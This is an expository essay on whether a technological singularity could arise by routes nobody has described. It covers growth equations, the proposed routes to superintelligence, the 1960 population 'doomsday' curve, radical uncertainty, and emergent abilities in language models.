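# Whether a singularity could come about in ways not yet understood, and how to assess risks nobody has foreseen

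## What is meant by a singularity and by an unforeseen risk

A technological singularity is a supposed break in human history that would result from accelerating growth, usually in machine intelligence. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar idea before his death in 1957, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the term popular in the 1990s. Most of the debate since then has been about one possible cause, AI systems designing better AI systems. Researchers have paid less attention to whether a singularity could come from a cause that nobody has described, and to what anyone could sensibly say about its likelihood. The question is awkward partly because people use "singularity" for several different things, and "not yet understood" covers kinds of ignorance that have little in common.

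### A quantity, accelerating growth and a break

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses a three-part definition from the overview by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) in *Singularity Hypotheses*. Anyone who proposes a singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity, claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

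The quantity that grows in Thorstad's definition is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Eden and colleagues report that other writers have chosen computations per second per dollar, economic output, or the rate of energy flow through a system. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, later added superintelligence (minds far beyond the human range) as a requirement. Under that stricter definition, runaway growth in economic output without superhuman minds would not count. The looser definition better suits a question about causes not yet described, because nobody can know in advance which quantity such a cause would increase.

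"Accelerating" can describe growth in absolute or relative terms. When a quantity grows from 1 unit to 2 and then from 2 to 4, its growth speeds up in absolute terms but is steady in relative terms, because it doubles each time. This is exponential growth, in which the percentage rate never changes. Thorstad points out that it is often too slow for the dramatic change people have in mind. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Most models of a singularity therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate rises as the quantity rises. In one such model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. However, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) notes in *The Singularity May Never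 Be Near* that many proponents argue only for exponential growth.

The break is a separate claim from the acceleration, and people have accepted either one without the other. The physicist Eric Chaisson grants that change accelerates and that superintelligence may arrive, but he denies that this would matter more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier steps in evolution. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes the opposite case, called linear takeover. Machine intelligence rises at a constant pace from far below the human level, with few people noticing, then crosses the rather narrow human range and keeps rising. This would be a break in history without acceleration, so it is not a singularity under the three-part definition, though that distinction would matter little to the people living through it. Unforeseen catastrophes are therefore a wider category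 than unforeseen singularities, and an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### An infinity, an explosion and a horizon

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Much of the confusion comes from running together three uses of the word.

In mathematics, the relevant kind of singularity is a point where the value of a function goes to infinity. The best-known example in this field concerns human population rather than machines. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-workers fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, with population inversely proportional to the time left before a certain date. On this curve, the population doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. Starting from 1960, it doubles by about 1993, again by about 2010 and again by about 2018, and the doublings keep getting closer together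 until the curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In October, a month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the population was still finite, and it remains finite now that the date has passed.

This does not refute hyperbolic models in general. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity. He treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then, when a factor outside the equation takes over. Until that happens, a hyperbola may fit better than any equally simple curve. This is a fair defence, but the population case shows that the outside factor can take over early. Population growth fell away from the hyperbola in the 1970s, half a century before the date at which the curve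 reaches infinity, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection in which the population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The second use of the word refers to a process, an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", which could design better ones still. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Intelligence would not have to become infinite, and the process could stop at physical limits after machines had far surpassed human intelligence.

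The third use concerns prediction. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. This is Ulam's report of the conversation, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, commented that von Neumann was apparently thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Vinge wrote of a point where old models must be thrown away, and of science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". Later authors linked this to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing.

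Yudkowsky divided the debate into three schools of thought, which stress accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He wrote that the schools' core claims support each other but their strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, a person who extends today's trend in computer hardware to 2099 assumes that no intelligence explosion will change the trend and that no event horizon prevents prediction that far ahead. The term "singularity" is clearer if it refers only to the break in history itself. An intelligence explosion is then one way the break might happen, an infinity is a feature of some equations that describe it, and an event horizon is a limit on what people can foresee.

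### What "not yet understood" can mean

A route here means any causal process that could produce a singularity. Some routes are fairly well worked out. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a study from the research non-profit Forethought, describes how AI progress could feed back on itself through software, chip technology and chip production. Researchers have written equations for the software loop, and Li and colleagues have derived a probability distribution for when their version of it would run away. A modelled route is one with a quantitative model of this sort. Such a model gives people numbers to argue about, but it does not make the route likely or even possible.

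Other routes are named, meaning that they have been described but have no working model. One is the metasystem transition, in which many separate systems become parts of a larger one with its own level of control. Single cells did this when they formed multicellular bodies, and some theorists expect humanity to do something similar by merging into a super-organism. Sandberg calls the idea largely qualitative and notes that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of the parts. Vinge's suggestion that large computer networks might "wake up" also lacks a detailed model. Ordinary scientific work could develop these ideas by specifying the parts, how they interact and what to measure, and by looking for analogies in past transitions. Some of this work has begun. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has compared an accelerating metasystem transition to a population model that produces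 hyperbolic growth, which is a first step towards a working model.

An unknown route is one that no one has described, and it is impossible to give a current example, because to give one would be to describe it. Only the past can supply examples. Around 1904 the American historian Henry Adams measured technological progress by the coal that society burned, wrote a formula for its acceleration, and later used such formulas to argue that a singularity would arrive by about 2025. Eden and colleagues think he was probably the first writer to describe a technological singularity. Adams had the acceleration and the break, but no notion of software that improves software. The route that now dominates the debate was unknown to him, and more or less unknown to everybody. (More or less, because the novelist Samuel Butler had already imagined machines evolving past human beings in 1872. Clean examples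 are hard to find.)

Once Good had written his paragraph, that route was no longer unknown, although nothing about machines had changed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a model of catastrophic risk. It sorts possible events into those no one has imagined, those that have been imagined but have not happened, and those that have happened. Writing a scenario moves an event from the first group to the second, so no one can study unknown routes one at a time. Researchers can search for unknown routes, though each one they find is then known, or they can reason about the whole class, for instance by giving a probability to the catch-all hypothesis that none of the stated explanations is true. Improving a model of a known route, such as software feedback, does not help with either.

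Even when the route to a singularity is familiar, no one may know what would follow. In the model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at random, faster and faster. The model gives the time at which this process explodes but defines nothing after that moment. Yudkowsky, setting out the horizon view, used the chess computer Deep Blue to explain why the aftermath is hard to predict. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at its level. More precise growth rates would not help with this problem, but studying what such systems aim at might, and so might making plans that hold up under several quite different outcomes.

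An unknown route can also lead to a familiar outcome. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence and listed several ways it might come about. Even if he had missed one, his thoughts about living alongside such minds would still apply. People who are wrong about the route can therefore still benefit from preparing for the outcome, but not from watching the particular route they expected.

### Risk, uncertainty and what is on no list

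In everyday speech, a risk is a harm that might happen, and safety engineers add that its size depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An unforeseen risk is a contradiction in Knight's terms, because no one can have measured the chance of something that no one has thought of. The phrase makes sense only with the everyday meaning of "risk", as a possible harm that is missing from the assessor's list.

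Liver damage from a new drug is a risk in Knight's sense, or close to it. Carpenter and colleagues point out that doctors know what liver damage is and what harm it does, so the open question is how often it follows from a given dose, which trials can measure. By contrast, a US government insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The programme specified the event down to the street corner and the wind speed, but there is no record of such attacks from which to work out how often they occur. This is Knightian uncertainty as Carpenter and colleagues describe it, in which people can list the events but cannot assign the probabilities.

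In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King replace Knight's pair of terms with resolvable and radical uncertainty. A person can remove resolvable uncertainty by looking something up, or represent it with a known probability distribution, as with a roulette wheel. Radical uncertainty allows neither. Carpenter and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean that some of the relevant events cannot even be conceived, and this is the meaning that matters for unknown routes to a singularity. Kay and King's meaning also includes events of a known type. They offer COVID-19 as a classic case, where people expected pandemics but had no basis for a probability that a virus would emerge in Wuhan in December 2019. King has compared radical uncertainty to the "unknown unknowns" made famous by the US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, adding that it goes much further.

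An incomplete list of outcomes can make every probability assigned to it wrong, whereas a missing probability does not. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one. If a person carefully assigns probabilities to only the outcomes she has thought of and makes them add up to one, she leaves no room for the others.

An unknown unknown is something the person assessing a risk has not thought of, though a colleague may know it well. An unknown route to a singularity is one that nobody has thought of, so asking other people is far less likely to reveal it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 standard safety tests for AI systems by whether people are aware of the danger being tested and whether they understand it. It classes 170 tests as known knowns, 33 as known unknowns and 5 as unknown knowns, meaning problems that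 specialists have documented but safety testers have overlooked. Only 2 looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. The count concerns flaws in present systems and provides little direct evidence about singularities, but it suggests that testing strongly favours dangers people have already identified.

### Credence and conditional probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. It is not a measured frequency, so a person can have a credence about an event that has never happened. King and Kay think attaching such numbers to all possible future events is misguided because it produces spurious precision. They have a point, and a credence in an unknown route to a singularity should not be mistaken for a measurement. Assigning credences has the more modest use of forcing a person to keep her beliefs consistent with one another and to separate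 questions that sound alike.

Two of those questions are easy to confuse. The first is how likely it is that an unknown route will produce a singularity. The second is how likely it is, if a singularity does happen, that an unknown route produced it. The answer to the second is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing assuming another is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the thing assumed.

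Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a singularity this century, made up of 18 points for routes that someone has described and 2 points for unknown ones. Her answer to the first question is 2 percent, and her answer to the second is 2 divided by 20, or 10 percent. If a good argument then persuades her that the described routes are only half as likely as she thought, her total drops to 11 percent, and her answer to the second question, the conditional probability, rises to 2 divided by 11, or about 18 percent. Her answer to the first question is still 2 percent, because the argument did not make a singularity by an unknown route any more likely.

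An argument can also lower both parts at once. Thorstad gives the singularity hypothesis a low prior probability, meaning that he considers it unlikely before weighing the particular evidence for it. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field of research. If that holds for both described and undescribed processes, the forecaster might divide both of her figures by ten, leaving 1.8 points for the known routes and 0.2 for the unknown ones. The unknown routes' share would be back at 10 percent, but the chance that one of them produces a singularity would have fallen to one in five hundred.

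## The proposed routes to a singularity and the growth equation behind them

A forecaster needs to know which routes to a singularity people have described before assigning separate probabilities to described and undescribed ones. Writers have listed routes since 1965, and the lists differ in length and in how much work has gone into each route. Most of the quantified routes are based on one short equation, which can be used to work out fairly exactly what an undescribed route would have to do.

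### Lists of routes since 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the earliest list of routes to a singularity, gives only one, an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and he had no doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues disagree that an explosion is certain. A machine that designs better machines may produce a burst of progress that fades if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, or if one scarce input holds up all the others.

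By 1993 Vinge had identified four routes to a singularity: computers that become superhumanly intelligent on their own, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that a person and a computer amount to one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He guessed that it was much easier than AI, because people already have the abilities that are hardest to build, and he remarked that most of its developers did not recognise it as such. People may not notice when a route starts, even if it has already been described. Even on the AI route, Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise the researchers involved, who might have been "just tweaking some parameters".

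In a talk, Vinge (2005) listed fine-grained distributed systems as a separate route. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, called this route Digital Gaia, a network of sensors, processors and devices that act on the physical world, spread through nearly every object and through people's bodies. He had mentioned a similar idea in passing in 1993, when he wrote that, with computers embedded everywhere, human artefacts as a whole might seem to have suddenly awakened. By 2010 he no longer listed biology as a separate route, and wrote that in this context it "doesn't have legs".

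Vinge counted the broad range of projects among the strongest arguments that a singularity was likely. That argument works best if the routes can fail independently. His routes were not fully independent, because three of the four he listed in 1993 depended on better computer hardware, and a long stall in hardware would have held back all three.

Vinge had listed kinds of superhuman mind. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought instead listed three feedback loops through which better AI leads to further improvements in AI. Their rough estimates for each loop are as follows.

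| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other non-hardware techniques | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | The design of chips | Many months to refit factories and print chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through robot-built factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

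The percentages assume that AI has fully automated the work, and they set aside human obstacles such as regulation or war. They are based on whether doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output, in which case each doubling arrives sooner than the last. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is why the odds of acceleration are no better than even. The loops most likely to accelerate also take the longest to complete a cycle. On these estimates, all three loops running together would have about a 90 percent chance of accelerating.

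*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, assumes that human-level AI (AGI) already exists and lists four pathways to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system more capable than large human organisations. One pathway is to keep scaling up computing power, models and data. Another is recursive improvement, which covers Good's route and includes AI systems that write training material for their successors or divide labour among themselves. On a third pathway, a large group of AI agents is collectively superintelligent. This is related to the idea of patchwork AGI, in which a network has general abilities that none of its members has.

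The remaining pathway is an algorithmic paradigm shift, a change as drastic as a new architecture or way of training. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from "evolutions" of today's methods, such as giving models a better memory, which large teams are already pursuing. They speculate about a few true shifts, for instance to analogue computing or to hardware modelled on neurons, but they call predicting such shifts and their effects "near impossible". They say nobody should dismiss the pathway for that reason, and they recommend work on the limits of intelligence in general, which would stay valid whatever method came next. Since most of what this pathway covers is undiscovered, it works as a placeholder for unknown routes within one field, the design of AI algorithms. It doesn't cover a route through biology, or through something nobody connects with computing.

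Some of the listed routes have been modelled, while others have only been named. Scaling has models, and Genewein and colleagues say it is the only one of their four pathways for which forecasters can fit models to past data. Recursive improvement also has models, but no historical precedent to check them against. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* (2025) explained the three loops only qualitatively and pointed to later mathematical work. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled feedback between fields of research together with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, they automated all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model reached a singularity within six years.

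Paradigm shifts have been proposed as a route to a singularity but not modeled. The same is true of Digital Gaia and Vinge's other non-AI routes, for which he described promising projects but wrote no equations. For groups of agents, researchers have begun to measure how performance changes with the number of agents, but they understand the dynamics of such groups poorly.

### The growth equation

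Let X be the quantity that grows and t the time in years. The simplest equation that covers slowing, steady and accelerating growth is

dX/dt = aX^(1+k)

The left side is the speed at which X grows. The constant a scales that speed, and k sets how strongly X feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, aX^k. This rate is constant if k is zero, rises as X rises if k is positive, and falls as X rises if k is negative. Ord uses the same equation with r in place of 1+k.

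To solve it for any k other than zero, put everything that involves X on one side:

X^−(1+k) dX = a dt

Then add up both sides, from the starting value X0 at time zero to the value X at time t:

(X0^−k − X^−k) / k = at

Rearranging gives X at any time:

X = (X0^−k − akt)^(−1/k)

When k is positive, the bracket shrinks as time passes. X equals 1 divided by a power of that bracket, so X grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero. The bracket reaches zero when akt equals X0^−k, which gives the blow-up time:

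t* = 1 / (a k X0^k)

Since aX0^k is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1 divided by the product of k and the current growth rate. When k = 0, this formula would divide by zero, and the solution is instead the ordinary exponential, X = X0e^(at), which is finite on every date.

Suppose that X starts at 1 and grows at first by 10 percent a year, so a is 0.1.

| k | X after 5 years | X after 10 years | Blow-up time |
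|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | Infinite | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 100 years |
| 0 | 1.65 | 2.72 | Never |
| −0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | Never |

With k at −0.5, X keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. After a century X has reached 36, and its growth rate has dropped from 10 percent to under 2. The exponential has reached about 22,000 by then.

It is hard to tell from the early years which row applies, because few measures of technological progress are precise enough to separate the curves. After five years, the curve for k = 0.1, which will eventually blow up, differs by little more than 1 percent from the curve for k = 0, which never will.

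The value of k also depends on the choice of X. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have climbed in roughly a straight line. Ratings are logarithmic, so the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The same progress therefore has a k of −1 when measured by rating and 0 when measured by odds. Whether the curve reaches infinity at a finite date depends less on the choice of scale, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

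### How a route enters the equation

In this equation, only the sign of k determines whether growth ever blows up. If it does, a larger value of a makes that happen sooner. Whether a proposed route leads to runaway growth therefore depends on the feedback it adds to k.

Cunningham and colleagues show how to add up that feedback using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its links, and the total feedback is the sum of the strengths of all the loops. This total is the exponent 1+k, so growth accelerates on its own if the total is above 1, which means k is above zero. Their rough calibration puts today's total for AI below 1 but rising.

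Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 percent improvement in AI algorithms directly raises the rate of further improvement by 0.5 percent. The figure is below 1 because the easiest ideas are found first. The same improvement also makes AI systems 0.8 percent more capable, and each 1 percent of capability speeds up research by 0.5 percent, so this second loop adds 0.4. The total is 0.9, k is −0.1, and progress gradually slows. If a loop that nobody has described adds another 0.2, the total becomes 1.1 and k becomes 0.1. With a starting growth rate of 10 percent a year, that leads to a blow-up after 100 years. There would be no blow-up without the undescribed loop, even though it is the weakest of the three.

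The same loop would matter less if the known loops were already strong. If they totaled 1.5, the blow-up would come after 20 years without the extra loop and after about 14 with it. An unknown route therefore makes the most difference when the known ones fall just short of causing a blow-up.

So an unknown route is an unknown source of positive k in this equation. The route has to form a closed loop, in which more of X leads, through a chain of causes, to faster growth of X. The strengths of the links in the chain multiply, so if one link has zero strength, the whole loop does too. The loop may also run between things that look harmless separately. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette modelled population, capital, research and technology, and found that the combination could accelerate dramatically even though none of the parts did so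 in isolation.

For the software loop, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) derives k from λ, which measures how strongly research output responds to research effort, and β, which measures how quickly further improvements get harder. Once AI does all the research, better software means more research effort, and k equals λ − β. One calculation in the paper puts k at 0.39. At that value, the growth rate rises tenfold by the time software quality has doubled about 8.5 times, an improvement of roughly 370-fold.

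Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason for caution about such figures. Analysts usually infer the strength of the loop from past growth, when the number of researchers grew slowly enough for organisations to learn how to divide up the work. Many automated researchers added at once might get in each other's way far more than the historical figures suggest, which would make k lower than expected.

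Genewein and colleagues estimate that scaling increases effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 from hardware, 2.5 from spending and 3 from algorithms, and round down. That is exponential growth, with k at zero, so scaling would need another loop, such as AI-driven research or profits reinvested in chips, to produce a blow-up. Scaling could still change history without a blow-up. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

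A paradigm shift could cause a single leap in X, raise a permanently, or strengthen a loop and so raise k. People who say that a breakthrough could "cause a singularity" rarely specify which they mean. If k is zero or below, a leap in X produces a more capable system but no runaway. If k is 0.5, a leap from 1 to 4 would cut the time to the blow-up from the 20 years shown in the table to 10.

### When each round takes time

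The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in rounds. Ord calls the time for one cycle of a feedback loop its generation time. He proves that growth in rounds can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit before that date. If each round takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so total growth over that period is finite however large each improvement is.

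The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three months, and so on. The times add up to four years, when the speed becomes infinite. This matches the k = 1 curve with a starting growth rate of 25 percent a year.

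If each doubling takes at least three months, about the time Forethought gives for training a leading model, the doublings stop getting closer together after the fourth, three and three-quarter years in. From then on, speed grows sixteenfold every year, which is extremely fast but only exponential. AI could lower the three-month minimum by shortening training, though Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would speed up for a while, settle into much faster exponential growth and finally level off.

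Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. In Ord's example, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of X, rather than with a power of X as in the equation above. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes a similar distinction and reserves the word "singularity" for curves that reach infinity in finite time. As Vinge noted in 2005, a break in history does not require an infinity. A k that stays positive for only a few years might be enough to cause one.

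How long hyperbolic growth would last is disputed. Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, citing Thorstad's case against it, and they expect friction to turn any real growth curve into an S-curve. They say nobody knows at what point growth from automated AI research will start to level off.

### A test on two thousand years of population

World population offers a long test of the equation, and the 1960 curve took it to infinity on 13 November 2026. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) contrasts people with other animals. In most species, a larger population means more competition for food and easier hunting for predators, so growth slows as numbers rise, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The paper proposes that people differ because they communicate and can form coalitions against nature, and that more people may make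 a more effective coalition. On that hypothesis, the growth rate rises with the population, as in the equation above with a positive k.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Their version uses the reciprocal of k, which they estimated at 0.990, so k is about 1.01. The fit put the blow-up date at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The physicist Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that they chose 13 November as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

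The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7 percent over two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, given the equation and the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the curve put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) makes clear that von Foerster and colleagues did not believe the population would actually become infinite. They argued instead for a control mechanism, nicknamed a "peoplo-stat", that would cut the average family to a little over two children.

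Researchers give different dates for when the data left the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* puts the start of the divergence only a few years after the 1960 article. Johansen and Sornette point to 1970, when the growth rate of world population peaked, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence was evident from the late 1970s. Yakovenko puts it after 2000. The dates differ partly because some refer to the growth rate and others to total population, and a fall in the growth rate takes decades to show in the total. The 1960 formula gives 6.9 billion people for the year 2000, not far above the true figure of about 6.1 billion. For 2023 it gives roughly 50 billion, while the true figure was about 8 billion.

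The immediate reason was that birth rates fell, but Yakovenko offers a deeper one. On a hyperbola with k = 1, the time population needs to grow substantially equals the time left until the blow-up, so it was 300 years three centuries ago and 200 years a century later. By the late twentieth century it was shorter than a human lifetime, and he argues that growth cannot accelerate past that point. This is close to Ord's argument about generation times, with people in place of AI models. It explains why the acceleration had to end but not why the growth rate then fell, since a minimum generation time alone would have left population growing at a high, steady rate. Explaining the fall requires something that turned the feedback negative, and neither coalitions nor lifespans do that.

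Yakovenko also refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that the fast hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030, applies only from about 1700, and that the population is now levelling off towards a peak. The hyperbola probably stopped fitting before 2000, the date he gives, because it puts the population that year at about 8.5 billion, some 40 percent too high. He forecasts a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, whereas the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. His maximum already looks too low, because the population in his data was 8.06 billion in 2023, and at recent growth of around 70 million a year it would pass 8.23 billion within two and a half years.

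In Yakovenko's fit, population before 1700 followed a slower curve that would have reached infinity in about the year 3130. Around 1693 growth became four times as fast, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels, and the blow-up date became 1,100 years earlier. In the equation, *a* rose fourfold while *k* stayed at about 1, so an unforeseen cause can act through *a* when the feedback is already positive. The change also casts doubt on the remark about Charlemagne. A forecaster in 1690 with the right equation and perfect data would have missed the new date by eleven centuries, because the population record up to then held no sign of the effect coal would have.

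## Emergence: when a whole does what its parts did not suggest

People might miss a route to a singularity even when they can see every part of it, because the parts together do something that none of them does alone, as in Johansen and Sornette's population model. This is usually called emergence, meaning that a whole behaves in a way nobody predicted from knowledge of its parts.

### Weak and strong emergence

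In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a property of a whole as weakly emergent if it follows from the parts, their rules and the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system or watching it run. One of his examples was the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and sends out six "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. The rules fit in two sentences and determine everything that happens, but the practical way to learn the number 1,103 is to run the steps.

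Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. David Chalmers defined a phenomenon in 2006 as strongly emergent if it arises from lower-level parts but nobody could deduce truths about it from truths about those parts, even in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case, while many philosophers think there are none. Chalmers also uses "weak emergence" more loosely than Bedau, for anything unexpected given the principles that govern the parts.

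Weak emergence is enough to create unforeseen risks, because behaviour that could in principle be derived from a system's parts can still surprise people if nobody has done the derivation. A language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, consists of stored numbers and rules of arithmetic, so its developers could in principle calculate every answer it will ever give. But calculating an answer means running the model, and there are far too many possible questions to try. Someone who finds strong emergence mystical can therefore still expect AI systems to behave in ways nobody predicted, and such behaviour is not evidence for strong emergence. People can discover weakly emergent behaviour by running a system, but they will see only what happens under the conditions they try.

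### Suddenness and surprise

Emergent changes can be predictable, and they can be slow, though many writers treat "emergent" as another word for "sudden". Freezing water is a standard example of emergence because the change is abrupt and a physicist would struggle to derive it from the study of a single molecule. Yet anyone with a freezer can predict it, because people learned about freezing by watching water rather than by studying its molecules. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, families who only want to avoid being a small minority move one at a time, and the town gradually becomes sharply segregated, which none of them wanted. Slow emergence may be more dangerous than sudden emergence, because there is no particular day on which anyone would notice it.

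Surprise is harder to separate from emergence. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of the nine AI agents in a group had to choose a service. In some groups all nine received the same number with their instructions, and in others each received a different number. Both conditions used the same set of numbers and prompts and differed only in the grouping. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly.

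Suppose there are two services and each agent picks the first when its number is even. If the numbers differ, the nine agents split roughly evenly. If they share a number, all nine pick the same service. Over many groups, half of all choices go to each service either way, so measurements of individual agents would show no difference. But a student of probability could predict the outcome in two lines of working, without a simulation. By Bedau's definition, then, the outcome is not emergent, and by Chalmers's looser one it depends on whom you ask. For assessing risks, whether the outcome counts as emergent matters less than whether anyone worked it out beforehand.

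### Emergent abilities in language models

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. As models grow, their average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve that developers can extrapolate. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues pointed out that performance on particular tasks often does not follow such a curve. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters, and on four- and five-digit addition until they reached 175 billion.

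One telling example is a test of word meanings called Word in Context. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM model then did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters without a significant change of architecture, so the remedy that GPT-3's developers had pointed to turned out to be unnecessary.

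In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer has L tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly

accuracy = p^L

This assumes errors are independent, which is not quite true. The probability p is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly as the loss falls. The table shows an invented example in which answers are five tokens long and the loss halves with each tenfold increase in model size.

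| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 13.5% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the smallest model up. An all-or-nothing score barely changes between the two smallest models, then rises sharply. A short test makes the rise look even more abrupt, because the smallest model gets only about one question in 3,000 right and would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100.

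Schaeffer and his co-authors used GPT-3 arithmetic to test whether the way abilities are measured can make improvement look sudden. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the improvement became gradual, and when they added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that measurement might explain the jumps, but thought it at best a partial explanation.

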